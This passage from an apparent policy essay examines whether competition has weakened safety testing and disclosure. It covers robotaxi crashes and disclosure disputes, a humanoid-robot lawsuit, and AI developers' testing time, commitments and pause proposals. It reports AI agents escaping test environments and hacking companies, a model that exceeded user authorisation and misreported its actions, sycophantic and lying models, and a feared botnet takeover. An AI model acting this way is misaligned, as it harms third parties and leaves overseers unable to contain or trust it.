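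That left the operator as the main safeguard. According to NTSB, the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator spent about a third of the trip looking down towards it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. NTSB described this kind of inattention as a typical effect of automation, because people watch a system less closely the more reliably it works. Uber had reason to expect the problem. In the ten months before the crash, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though managers seldom looked at the video from the cameras facing the operators.

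Until the autumn of 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and had one person do both jobs, which allowed it to run more test cars. The company had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager but had no background in safety management.

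Robert Sumwalt, NTSB's chairman at the time, said in a statement quoted by the trade magazine ISHN that Uber "did not make safety the top priority". But NTSB blamed poor safety management in its findings, which do not mention rivals or a deadline. Uber was competing fiercely, and a month before the crash it had settled a lawsuit in which Waymo, Google's sister company, accused it of using stolen trade secrets. The switch to one operator is the closest thing to evidence that this competition affected safety, since more test cars meant faster development. However, a company without rivals might also have wanted more testing for the same wages.

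Uber's later changes show that safer testing was possible. Before it returned to public roads nine months after the crash, it changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on, put a second person back in each car, and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. It also limited its tests to 25 mph.

Outsiders were unlikely to spot these weaknesses in advance. Arizona required no application for tests with a person in the car, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that state officials had collected no safety information from developers. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents across its test sites, but in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car, so a list of them would not have revealed the real danger. Information about the phone violations and the missing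 safety plan would have been much more useful, but nobody had asked Uber for it, so the company didn't need to claim it as a trade secret.

At the federal level, developers could choose whether to send NHTSA a safety self-assessment. By the time of NTSB's 2019 report, 16 had sent one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them.

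### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi then hit her. According to Cruise, its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

The engineering firm Exponent found that the car was trying to reach the kerb, although it was already in the kerbside lane. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that one camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. As in Tempe, the sensors detected a person whom the software failed to recognise.

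Cruise met state and federal officials the next day. Some employees already knew about the dragging but had not told the colleagues who were to brief the officials. Those colleagues found out "on the fly" while watching the video during the meetings, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the boards of Cruise and General Motors. It found that Cruise had intended to play the full video at each meeting, but that connection problems sometimes prevented this (Fortune, 2024). Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, because the company preferred to let officials see it in the video. Cruise sent them the complete video in the following weeks. According to Luu's summary of the inquiry, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) claims instead that the video Cruise played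 stopped before the dragging began.

Cruise gave journalists an incomplete video and did not correct the story later. It was preoccupied with showing that a human driver had caused the first collision, which was true.

Quinn Emanuel criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to regulators but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Cruise's later admission to federal prosecutors, in November 2024, that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. The report had left out the dragging.

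Cruise agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's utilities regulator $112,500, so the three penalties came to about $2.1 million. Cruise suffered far more damage when the DMV suspended its permit for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, after which it stopped its driverless service across the country. In December 2024, General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expansion and increasing competition.

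The Cruise case gives some support to the view that markets and regulators penalize companies for dangerous products. Cruise lost its business, and Waymo was already operating in the same city. But the heaviest penalties followed Cruise's handling of the facts as much as the crash itself, and they depended on officials discovering what had happened. There is little evidence that competition caused the software fault or the silence about it. The silence was not based on trade secrecy either. Regulators had a right to the information, and Cruise failed to tell them plainly.

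### Waymo's permit file

Waymo relied on trade secret law in a dispute over its application to operate in California. In October 2021, someone requested the application from the DMV under the state's public records law. The DMV invited Waymo to mark its trade secrets, then released a heavily redacted version. According to Government Technology, the redactions covered even some of the DMV's own questions.

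The requester objected. Waymo agreed to reveal some of the hidden passages, and the DMV said it would release the rest unless a court stopped it. Waymo sued in January 2022, arguing that the passages would show competitors how its cars carried out basic driving tasks and interacted with support staff, and what the company had learned from years of testing.

In a tentative ruling in *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), Sacramento County Superior Court granted a preliminary injunction blocking the release while the case continued. California law lets the owner of a trade secret keep it private unless this would tend to conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". The court saw no evidence of either. It thought Waymo was very likely to win and that disclosure could do the company great harm.

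But the court heard only Waymo's side, because the DMV did not oppose the injunction and the requester never appeared. Nobody argued that pedestrians or independent researchers needed the information, so the court did not have to weigh their interest against Waymo's. The agency was ready to release the file and the court prevented it, largely because nobody argued for disclosure. The case runs counter to Lyndon's suggestion that courts are more willing than agencies to order disclosure.

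DMV officials had the full application and could ask further questions before granting a permit. The secrecy applied to the public, so outside engineers could not check whether the officials had asked the right questions.

Waymo is much more open about its crashes. Its safety website gives the number of miles its cars have driven without anyone at the wheel, a list of crashes that researchers can download, and comparisons with estimated crash rates for human drivers. Waymo chooses the comparisons, but it also publishes the underlying data, so others can make their own. A company can therefore protect its methods and still let outsiders judge its results.

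### Tesla's crash reports

NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting gives outsiders a second source of information. In 2025, the order required companies to report certain crashes within five days of learning about them, according to Electrek's *Tesla is trying to hide 3 Robotaxi accidents*. But until May 2026, Tesla withheld the written account of every robotaxi crash as confidential business information.

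The redactions allowed outsiders to count Tesla's crashes without knowing what had caused them. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gave the total in February, when Tesla was still running a small fleet with human safety monitors on board. In the same month, EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compared the robotaxis' crash rate with three estimates for human drivers:

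| Estimate for human drivers | How much more often the robotaxis crashed |
|---|---|
| One minor collision per 229,000 miles (Tesla's figure for its own customers) | About 4 times |
| One crash per 500,000 miles (attributed to NHTSA) | Nearly 9 times |
| One crash per 200,000 miles (includes unreported minor collisions) | About 3.5 times |

The results depend heavily on what counts as a crash, since human drivers leave many minor bumps unreported. The sample is also only 14 crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 1.7 times the observed one. On Tesla's own benchmark, the robotaxis might crash anywhere from twice to nearly seven times as often as Tesla's customers. The crash rate also doesn't show who was at fault.

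The written accounts that Tesla later released showed researchers that remote driving was a hazard, which a simple count of crashes could not have shown. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that in both crashes where a remote operator was driving, a safety monitor was also behind the wheel. Better driving software might not have prevented these crashes, so Tesla also had to make remote driving safer.

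Tesla has not become equally open about its driver-assistance systems, which require the driver to stay alert. Around September 2026, Electrek found that Tesla still redacted the written account in 99.9% of its crash reports on these systems, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. Their openness, like that of the other robotaxi operators, weakens Tesla's case for secrecy, although Tesla may have more to lose if its technology is more distinctive. Electrek also notes that Tesla drivers have probably driven the most miles with such systems, so a high number of crashes does not by itself show that Tesla's cars are more dangerous.

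Without detailed records, critics use less reliable evidence. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) criticised the methods behind Tesla's safety statistics and cited former employees who had labelled video from its cars. The employees described a Tesla hitting a concrete wall and others nearly striking children. Such accounts can point to real faults but cannot show how common they are, especially if the company selects unusual videos for labelling.

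Disclosure rules can also discourage caution. California requires companies testing with a human driver to report each year how often the automated system disengages and the human takes over. The NTSB cites critics who warn that a developer could improve its figures by making the system hand over control less readily, even in situations it handles badly. Crash reports are harder to manipulate this way, but crashes are rarer than disengagements, and by the time one is reported someone may have been hurt.

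### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Humanoid robots have a much shorter record. The most detailed public allegations about their safety come from an employment lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, filed against the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), Gruendel alleges that the company dismissed several safety proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid robot to market quickly.

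According to Futurism, Gruendel says that in impact tests the company's F.02 robot moved at "super-human speed" and struck with twenty times the force at which people begin to feel pain. According to the law firm DDG's summary, the complaint describes forces well above those needed to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also describes a near miss, in which a robot cut a gash in a refrigerator, according to Ngo (2025) in *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI's robot could fracture*.

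The lawsuit also concerns what investors knew. Gruendel says he showed them a safety plan in the summer of 2025 and that it contributed to their decision to invest. Figure AI's chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, then allegedly "gutted" the plan. In September, a funding round valued the company at $39 billion, 15 times its value in early 2024. Gruendel says the company fired him that month, days after he complained to Edelberg and the chief executive, Brett Adcock, about the danger.

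Figure AI denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*. No ruling on the allegations appears to be public. Gruendel has a financial interest in the outcome, and the company has an interest in denying that its robots are dangerous.

The test results, if accurate, show how hard the robot could hit someone, but not how likely it was to do so. A car can also kill a pedestrian, and its safety depends on what prevents it from hitting one. Figure AI says its F.02 robots spent 11 months on an assembly line at a BMW factory in the United States. To judge the risk there, an outsider would need to know how close people came to the robots, how fast the robots moved, and what made them stop.

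If the claims about the safety plan are true, they complicate the case for market discipline. Investors rewarded a promise of safety, as defenders of competition would expect, but they could not easily tell that the company had changed its mind after they saw the plan. In the lawsuit, a senior safety engineer alleges under their own name that managers rejected specific precautions to release a product sooner. If proven, this would be unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure, but for now it is only an allegation.

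### Standards for robots that can fall over

Engineers already have standards for many kinds of robot. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for robots that help people in daily life. A 2016 document, ISO/TS 15066, gives limits on force and pressure for robot arms that work beside people. The limits differ by body part and are based largely on when contact starts to hurt. ISO included much of this material when it revised ISO 10218 in 2025.

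These limits show why safety can be expensive. ISO/TS 15066 treats the point of contact as a spring. If a moving part has effective mass m and speed v, and the spring has stiffness k, the greatest force during a collision is

F = v√(mk)

Force is therefore proportional to speed. If a robot hit with twenty times the force that causes pain, as Gruendel alleges, slowing it enough to reach the pain threshold would leave it at one-twentieth of its original speed. Padding lowers k and lighter limbs lower m, but force falls only with the square root of each, so making a limb four times lighter halves the force. A company can also keep people away from the robot or make it slow down when they approach, which preserves its speed the rest of the time.

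Stopping a walking robot safely in an emergency is another problem. The usual way to make a robot arm safe is to stop it and cut its power, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone. If it keeps its power so that it can balance, it can still move and hit people.

In 2025, an ISO committee was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, including legged robots. The committee has to decide what counts as a safe stop for such a machine, how much room to leave around it in case it falls, and how to test whether it can stay upright after a push or on a slippery floor. ISO projects can take three years, so the final text may not appear before 2028. Because the standard covers industrial robots, it would not set requirements for humanoids in homes with children or pets.

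Companies can still assess the risks of walking robots with general methods for machinery, and they can apply the existing limits on contact force. But without an agreed test, each company largely decides for itself what is safe enough. Customers have trouble comparing robots, and courts have no specific standard for judging a design. A company's internal safety plan therefore matters more, but outsiders can't normally see whether the company follows it.

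### Visible accidents and private records

A robot's physical harm is usually easier to see and to trace than the harm done by a chatbot or a coding agent, which should make market discipline stronger. In practice, outsiders needed more than the sight of an accident to learn what had gone wrong, and trade secret law was only one of the obstacles:

| Company | What outsiders could not see | Why they could not see it | How it became public, if it did |
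|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Phone violations and the missing safety plan | Arizona did not ask | NTSB investigated after a death |
| Cruise | The dragging | Cruise did not mention it | Officials obtained the full video |
| Waymo | Parts of its permit application | Trade secret claim | A court blocked its release |
| Tesla | Written accounts of crashes | Claims of confidential business information | Tesla released the robotaxi accounts but still redacts most others |
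| Figure AI | Alleged results of impact tests | No general duty to publish them | A former employee sued |

A broad reform of trade secret law would have mattered mainly in the Waymo and Tesla cases. The Uber and Figure AI cases concern information that companies did not have to collect or publish, and Cruise broke existing rules.

Self-driving cars are the most closely watched of these machines because they use public roads and because NHTSA requires crash reports even when nobody files a lawsuit. No similar federal order covers humanoid robots. American employers must report deaths and serious injuries to the workplace safety regulator, but if a robot damages a refrigerator without hurting anyone, the company may never disclose the incident. Such near misses reveal hazards before they cause injuries, and because they are more common than injuries, researchers could learn from them sooner.

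A large factory or warehouse operator can ask for a robot's incident history and refuse to install the robot without adequate evidence that it is safe. However, the operator may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the records, which would prevent it from sharing them with other buyers. A household buying one robot has much less bargaining power, and a pedestrian who encounters a delivery robot has none.

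## Whether AI developers have tested and disclosed less

Nobody counts the days that AI developers spend on safety tests the way NHTSA counts the crashes of automated cars. The evidence comes mainly from anonymous staff, the policies and system cards that developers publish, and outside groups that grade them. It covers how long developers test, whether they keep their commitments and how much they disclose. One of these can improve while another gets worse, since a developer can publish more tests while spending less time on each.

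### Time for testing

OpenAI gave some testers six months to evaluate GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, the Financial Times reported in April 2025. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, OpenAI compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week, according to a Washington Post report that July. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

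The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's developer conference, which opened the day after OpenAI presented the model. It also reported that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's system card, published that August, rated the model's persuasiveness as medium risk, only just above low. OpenAI's rules allowed the release of medium-risk models, so longer tests might not have changed the decision.

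Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, resigned in the week of the launch. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI staff and outside testers had told it they now had days for work that had once taken months. Some had less than a week to test o3, the company's next reasoning model. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that it had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also said that automation had made its tests more efficient. METR, an independent evaluator, wrote publicly that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

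Automation could explain part of the reduction in testing time. If software does in a day what took people a month, a shorter schedule does not necessarily mean weaker testing. But automated tests mostly look for problems that somebody has already thought of. A person who worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

More time for testing does not help a company that disregards what its testers find. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it released the update because other tests looked good and users in a trial liked it.

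System cards from 2026 contain a few details about testing time. Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that staff had used the model to debug its own evaluation software "under time pressure". The outside evaluator Apollo Research received the model less than two weeks before release and decided that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview described a 24-hour alignment review as a new precaution before staff began to use an early version widely. Developers do not report testing time in a common format, so these details cannot show whether average testing time has risen or fallen since 2025.

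Time before public release is also an incomplete measure, because a model can do harm before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for that test (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic said its Claude models were also running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

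Testers may have a good reason to turn safeguards off, since they need to know what a model can do without them, but the test environment then has to contain the model. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told Gioino and other reporters that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model. Chan thought missing safeguards and too little red-teaming were "potentially a factor" in recent incidents, but did not cite a specific case.

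### Commitments that companies weakened

In its revised safety framework of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

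The last promise limits how far standards could fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of misuse attempts and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could relax its own to 60% if it judged that the extra risk was small. The rival could not then use a similar clause to go below 50%, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stricter. But the least careful company would still determine how far the others may lower their safeguards.

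Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a unilateral commitment to pause if a model reached certain capabilities before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic now says it will delay a model that could pose catastrophic risks "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The new commitment therefore doesn't require a delay if Anthropic believes its rivals are level with it.

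Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Another reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, was that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

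Karnofsky's reason resembles the argument that disclosure duties discourage testing. If finding a dangerous capability would force a company to stop, its testers have a reason not to find it, and a less strict rule might produce more honest results. A company would face this pressure even without rivals, since any pause delays income, but competition makes it stronger because customers can leave during the pause.

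Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' policies. The group accuses OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project says this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. Deep in the safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

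In its defence, OpenAI said that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were meant to apply only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability the company had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

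The Midas Project describes similar disputes at two other companies:

- **Google:** In February 2026, it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first said that tests of the older model still applied, and then that it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have been the model behind the update all along.
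- **xAI:** In August 2025, it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

These cases suggest that companies interpret their rules loosely when they want to release a model. They do not show how often companies followed the rules, because a watchdog looks for violations.

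### What developers publish

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", so readers cannot tell how much each reason mattered. OpenAI warned in the same report that racing could lower safety standards across the industry. It also published a system card of about 60 pages on the model's hazards, which included some of its test results.

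In September 2024, OpenAI gave a similar mixture of reasons for hiding the reasoning traces of its o1 model, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI wanted to monitor the traces without first training them to look acceptable to readers, but it also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". Hiding the traces makes it harder for rivals to train their own models on them, and for outside researchers to check whether a model had planned to deceive its user. Google and Anthropic later replaced the full traces of some of their models with summaries.

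Several system cards have arrived late, and one never appeared:

| Model | Release | System card or model card | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | August 2024 | None that is widely reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | April 2025 | Google called the first version experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | August 2025 | None that is widely reported |

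A late model card matters most in the first weeks, when many people begin to use a model and outsiders have little to check it against. None of these companies attributed the delay to competition. They may have hurried the launch and left too little time to write up the tests, or they may have given the paperwork a low priority.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gives the longest series of scores. The average rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. Each edition covered a different group of companies, however, and the researchers revised the questions substantially for 2025. Only six companies appear in all three:

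| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

All six scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, so the changing list of companies explains only part of the decline. The average fell by 11 points for these six, compared with about 17 for the index as a whole. Harder questions may account for some of the remaining decline. Four of the six still scored higher than in 2023, while Meta and OpenAI went from the most open of the six to the least. The index also covers much besides safety, including data sources and computing power.

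For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June 2026. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Eight of the companies had also received grades the previous winter. Since then, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen, Meta's had risen, and the other three companies' grades had stayed the same.

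The panel criticized the leading companies more for what they promised than for how much they published. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored higher for sharing information than in any other area. But these three and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as models approached danger thresholds, and some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

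A lower overall grade does not necessarily mean that a developer did less testing, because the Future of Life Institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use in this edition, and either could lower a grade. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, although the panel assigned the grades independently.

### Tests and releases that point the other way

Developers publish far more safety results than they did in 2023. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports now run to hundreds of pages. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks. It praised OpenAI for running a broader range of tests and for working with outside testers in varied ways. Upcoming legal deadlines in the United States and Europe may explain some of this growth.

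A card's length is a limited measure of disclosure, because a long card can contain many easy tests and leave out an awkward one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Still, a 200-page card gives readers many more claims to check than a short one does, and companies in a simple race to the bottom would have little reason to write it.

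In April 2026, Anthropic also held back a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in almost every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks for them without human guidance. Some runs cost less than $50.

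A general release would presumably have brought in more money, at least at first, so Anthropic's decision to restrict the release is evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety. But the danger was unusually easy to see. Anthropic could demonstrate the attacks, the likely victims included large companies and governments, and a disaster would have been traceable to one model. Restricting a model also costs less than cancelling it, because partners can use it while the company works on safeguards.

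In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds, and OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions. The government therefore imposed some of the delays in 2026.

OpenAI stopped the release of a new model in September 2026 after the model failed to meet the company's safety threshold. The model had problems staying within what its user had authorised and reporting accurately on what it had done. These faults matter most for agents that can use people's files and accounts. Gioino reports that OpenAI also paused training that month, for the second time in three months, after another escape from a test environment.

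Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford added that outsiders need a way to find out how a company reaches such decisions. He also said that training a model to pass the tests it failed might not remove the underlying fault. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it strange that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

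Buyers would probably have noticed these faults, so OpenAI had commercial as well as ethical reasons to wait. The decision fits the idea of a race towards alignment, but it is weaker evidence that developers would wait when faults mainly hurt people who are not customers.

### How much competition explains

Companies' own statements are the most direct evidence that rivals affect safety decisions. OpenAI's 2025 clause explicitly depends on what another developer does. Kaplan cited competitors as a reason for ending Anthropic's pledge. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

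Such statements can also serve as excuses. A company that wants to drop an expensive promise looks better if it blames its rivals, and one that wants binding rules for the whole industry benefits from describing the race as unstoppable. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had created the race by resisting regulation for years. He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

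The evidence that competition plays a role is strongest for commitments, which companies' own policies explicitly link to rivals. The evidence on testing time comes mostly from one launch, GPT-4o. Reports connect its short test to a rival's event, but they rely on anonymous sources, and OpenAI disputes that it cut corners. Changes in disclosure can't be confidently attributed to competition because they have too many other possible explanations, including fear of copyright lawsuits and of attackers.

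Differences between companies also suggest that competition is not the whole explanation. Anthropic and xAI sell to many of the same customers, yet the institute's panel gave Anthropic a C+ and xAI an F. That gap must come largely from the companies' own choices, resources or values. Competition may still have lowered the standards of both.

Competition for customers and staff can also reward caution. When Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance in early 2026, its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. But within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified military networks, so Anthropic lost a contract and the military still had a supplier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a recruitment tactic in which new employees tell the companies they turned down which safety practice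 persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Amodei has an interest in this story, and the account gives no figures.

### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves AI models. Anthropic had long argued that a careful company could succeed and lead others to follow its example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons why setting an example was no longer enough: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

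The essay proposed three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

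Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Altman said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI had decided not to sell shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). More than 1,350 employees of frontier developers have also supported the idea by signing a statement called "Pacing the frontier", according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

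The leaders' agreement fits the race models, in which every company might prefer a slower pace but none wants to slow down alone. It also fits a more cynical reading, that the leader favors a common speed limit because it tends to preserve the leader's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for customers and investors' money is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf concludes that the industry should not regulate itself.

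Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. A delay that risks a company's lead is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the length of this delay and the reasons for it.

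Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström thought this far too little in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed six more generations of Claude, over which the waits would total only 12 weeks. Amodei's first essay had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

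### Whether competitors may agree to wait

Six days after the September essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September, when the other leaders answered Amodei.

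The plaintiffs complain that the companies replaced "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", as quoted by Huamani. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They think a competitive market encourages responsibility, and their lawyer warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The plaintiffs therefore use the defenders' view of competition to oppose a safety proposal.

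The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds automatically, such as price fixing, and judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. Felstead explains that a coordinated pause is a hard case because it might be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output, a classic offence under the Act.

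Companies that agree to limit competition cannot easily defend the agreement by citing danger to the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the rule of reason does not allow competitors to defend an agreement on the ground that competition itself is unreasonable. AI companies would need either to show that their agreement helped competition, for instance by making products that customers could trust, or to persuade Congress to make an exception.

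The plaintiffs also have to prove that an agreement existed. Public praise for a proposal may not be a promise to carry it out. Amodei had said that some forms of coordination would need government help, and he asked for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Each company can lawfully decide to test for longer, even if it hopes that others will follow.

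Legal uncertainty may discourage cooperation that courts would allow. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones already on sale. Felstead suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators. In December 2024, the American authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They could issue new guidelines, or review a particular plan in advance if companies asked.

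Congress could do more. An existing law on joint research makes courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But it excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a pause. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and remain open to review. A 2015 law already lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and Congress could do the same for information about dangerous AI capabilities.

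### Whether the White House accord binds anyone

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September, eleven days after the lawsuit. According to Gan, each company is to set up four layers of protection: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results.

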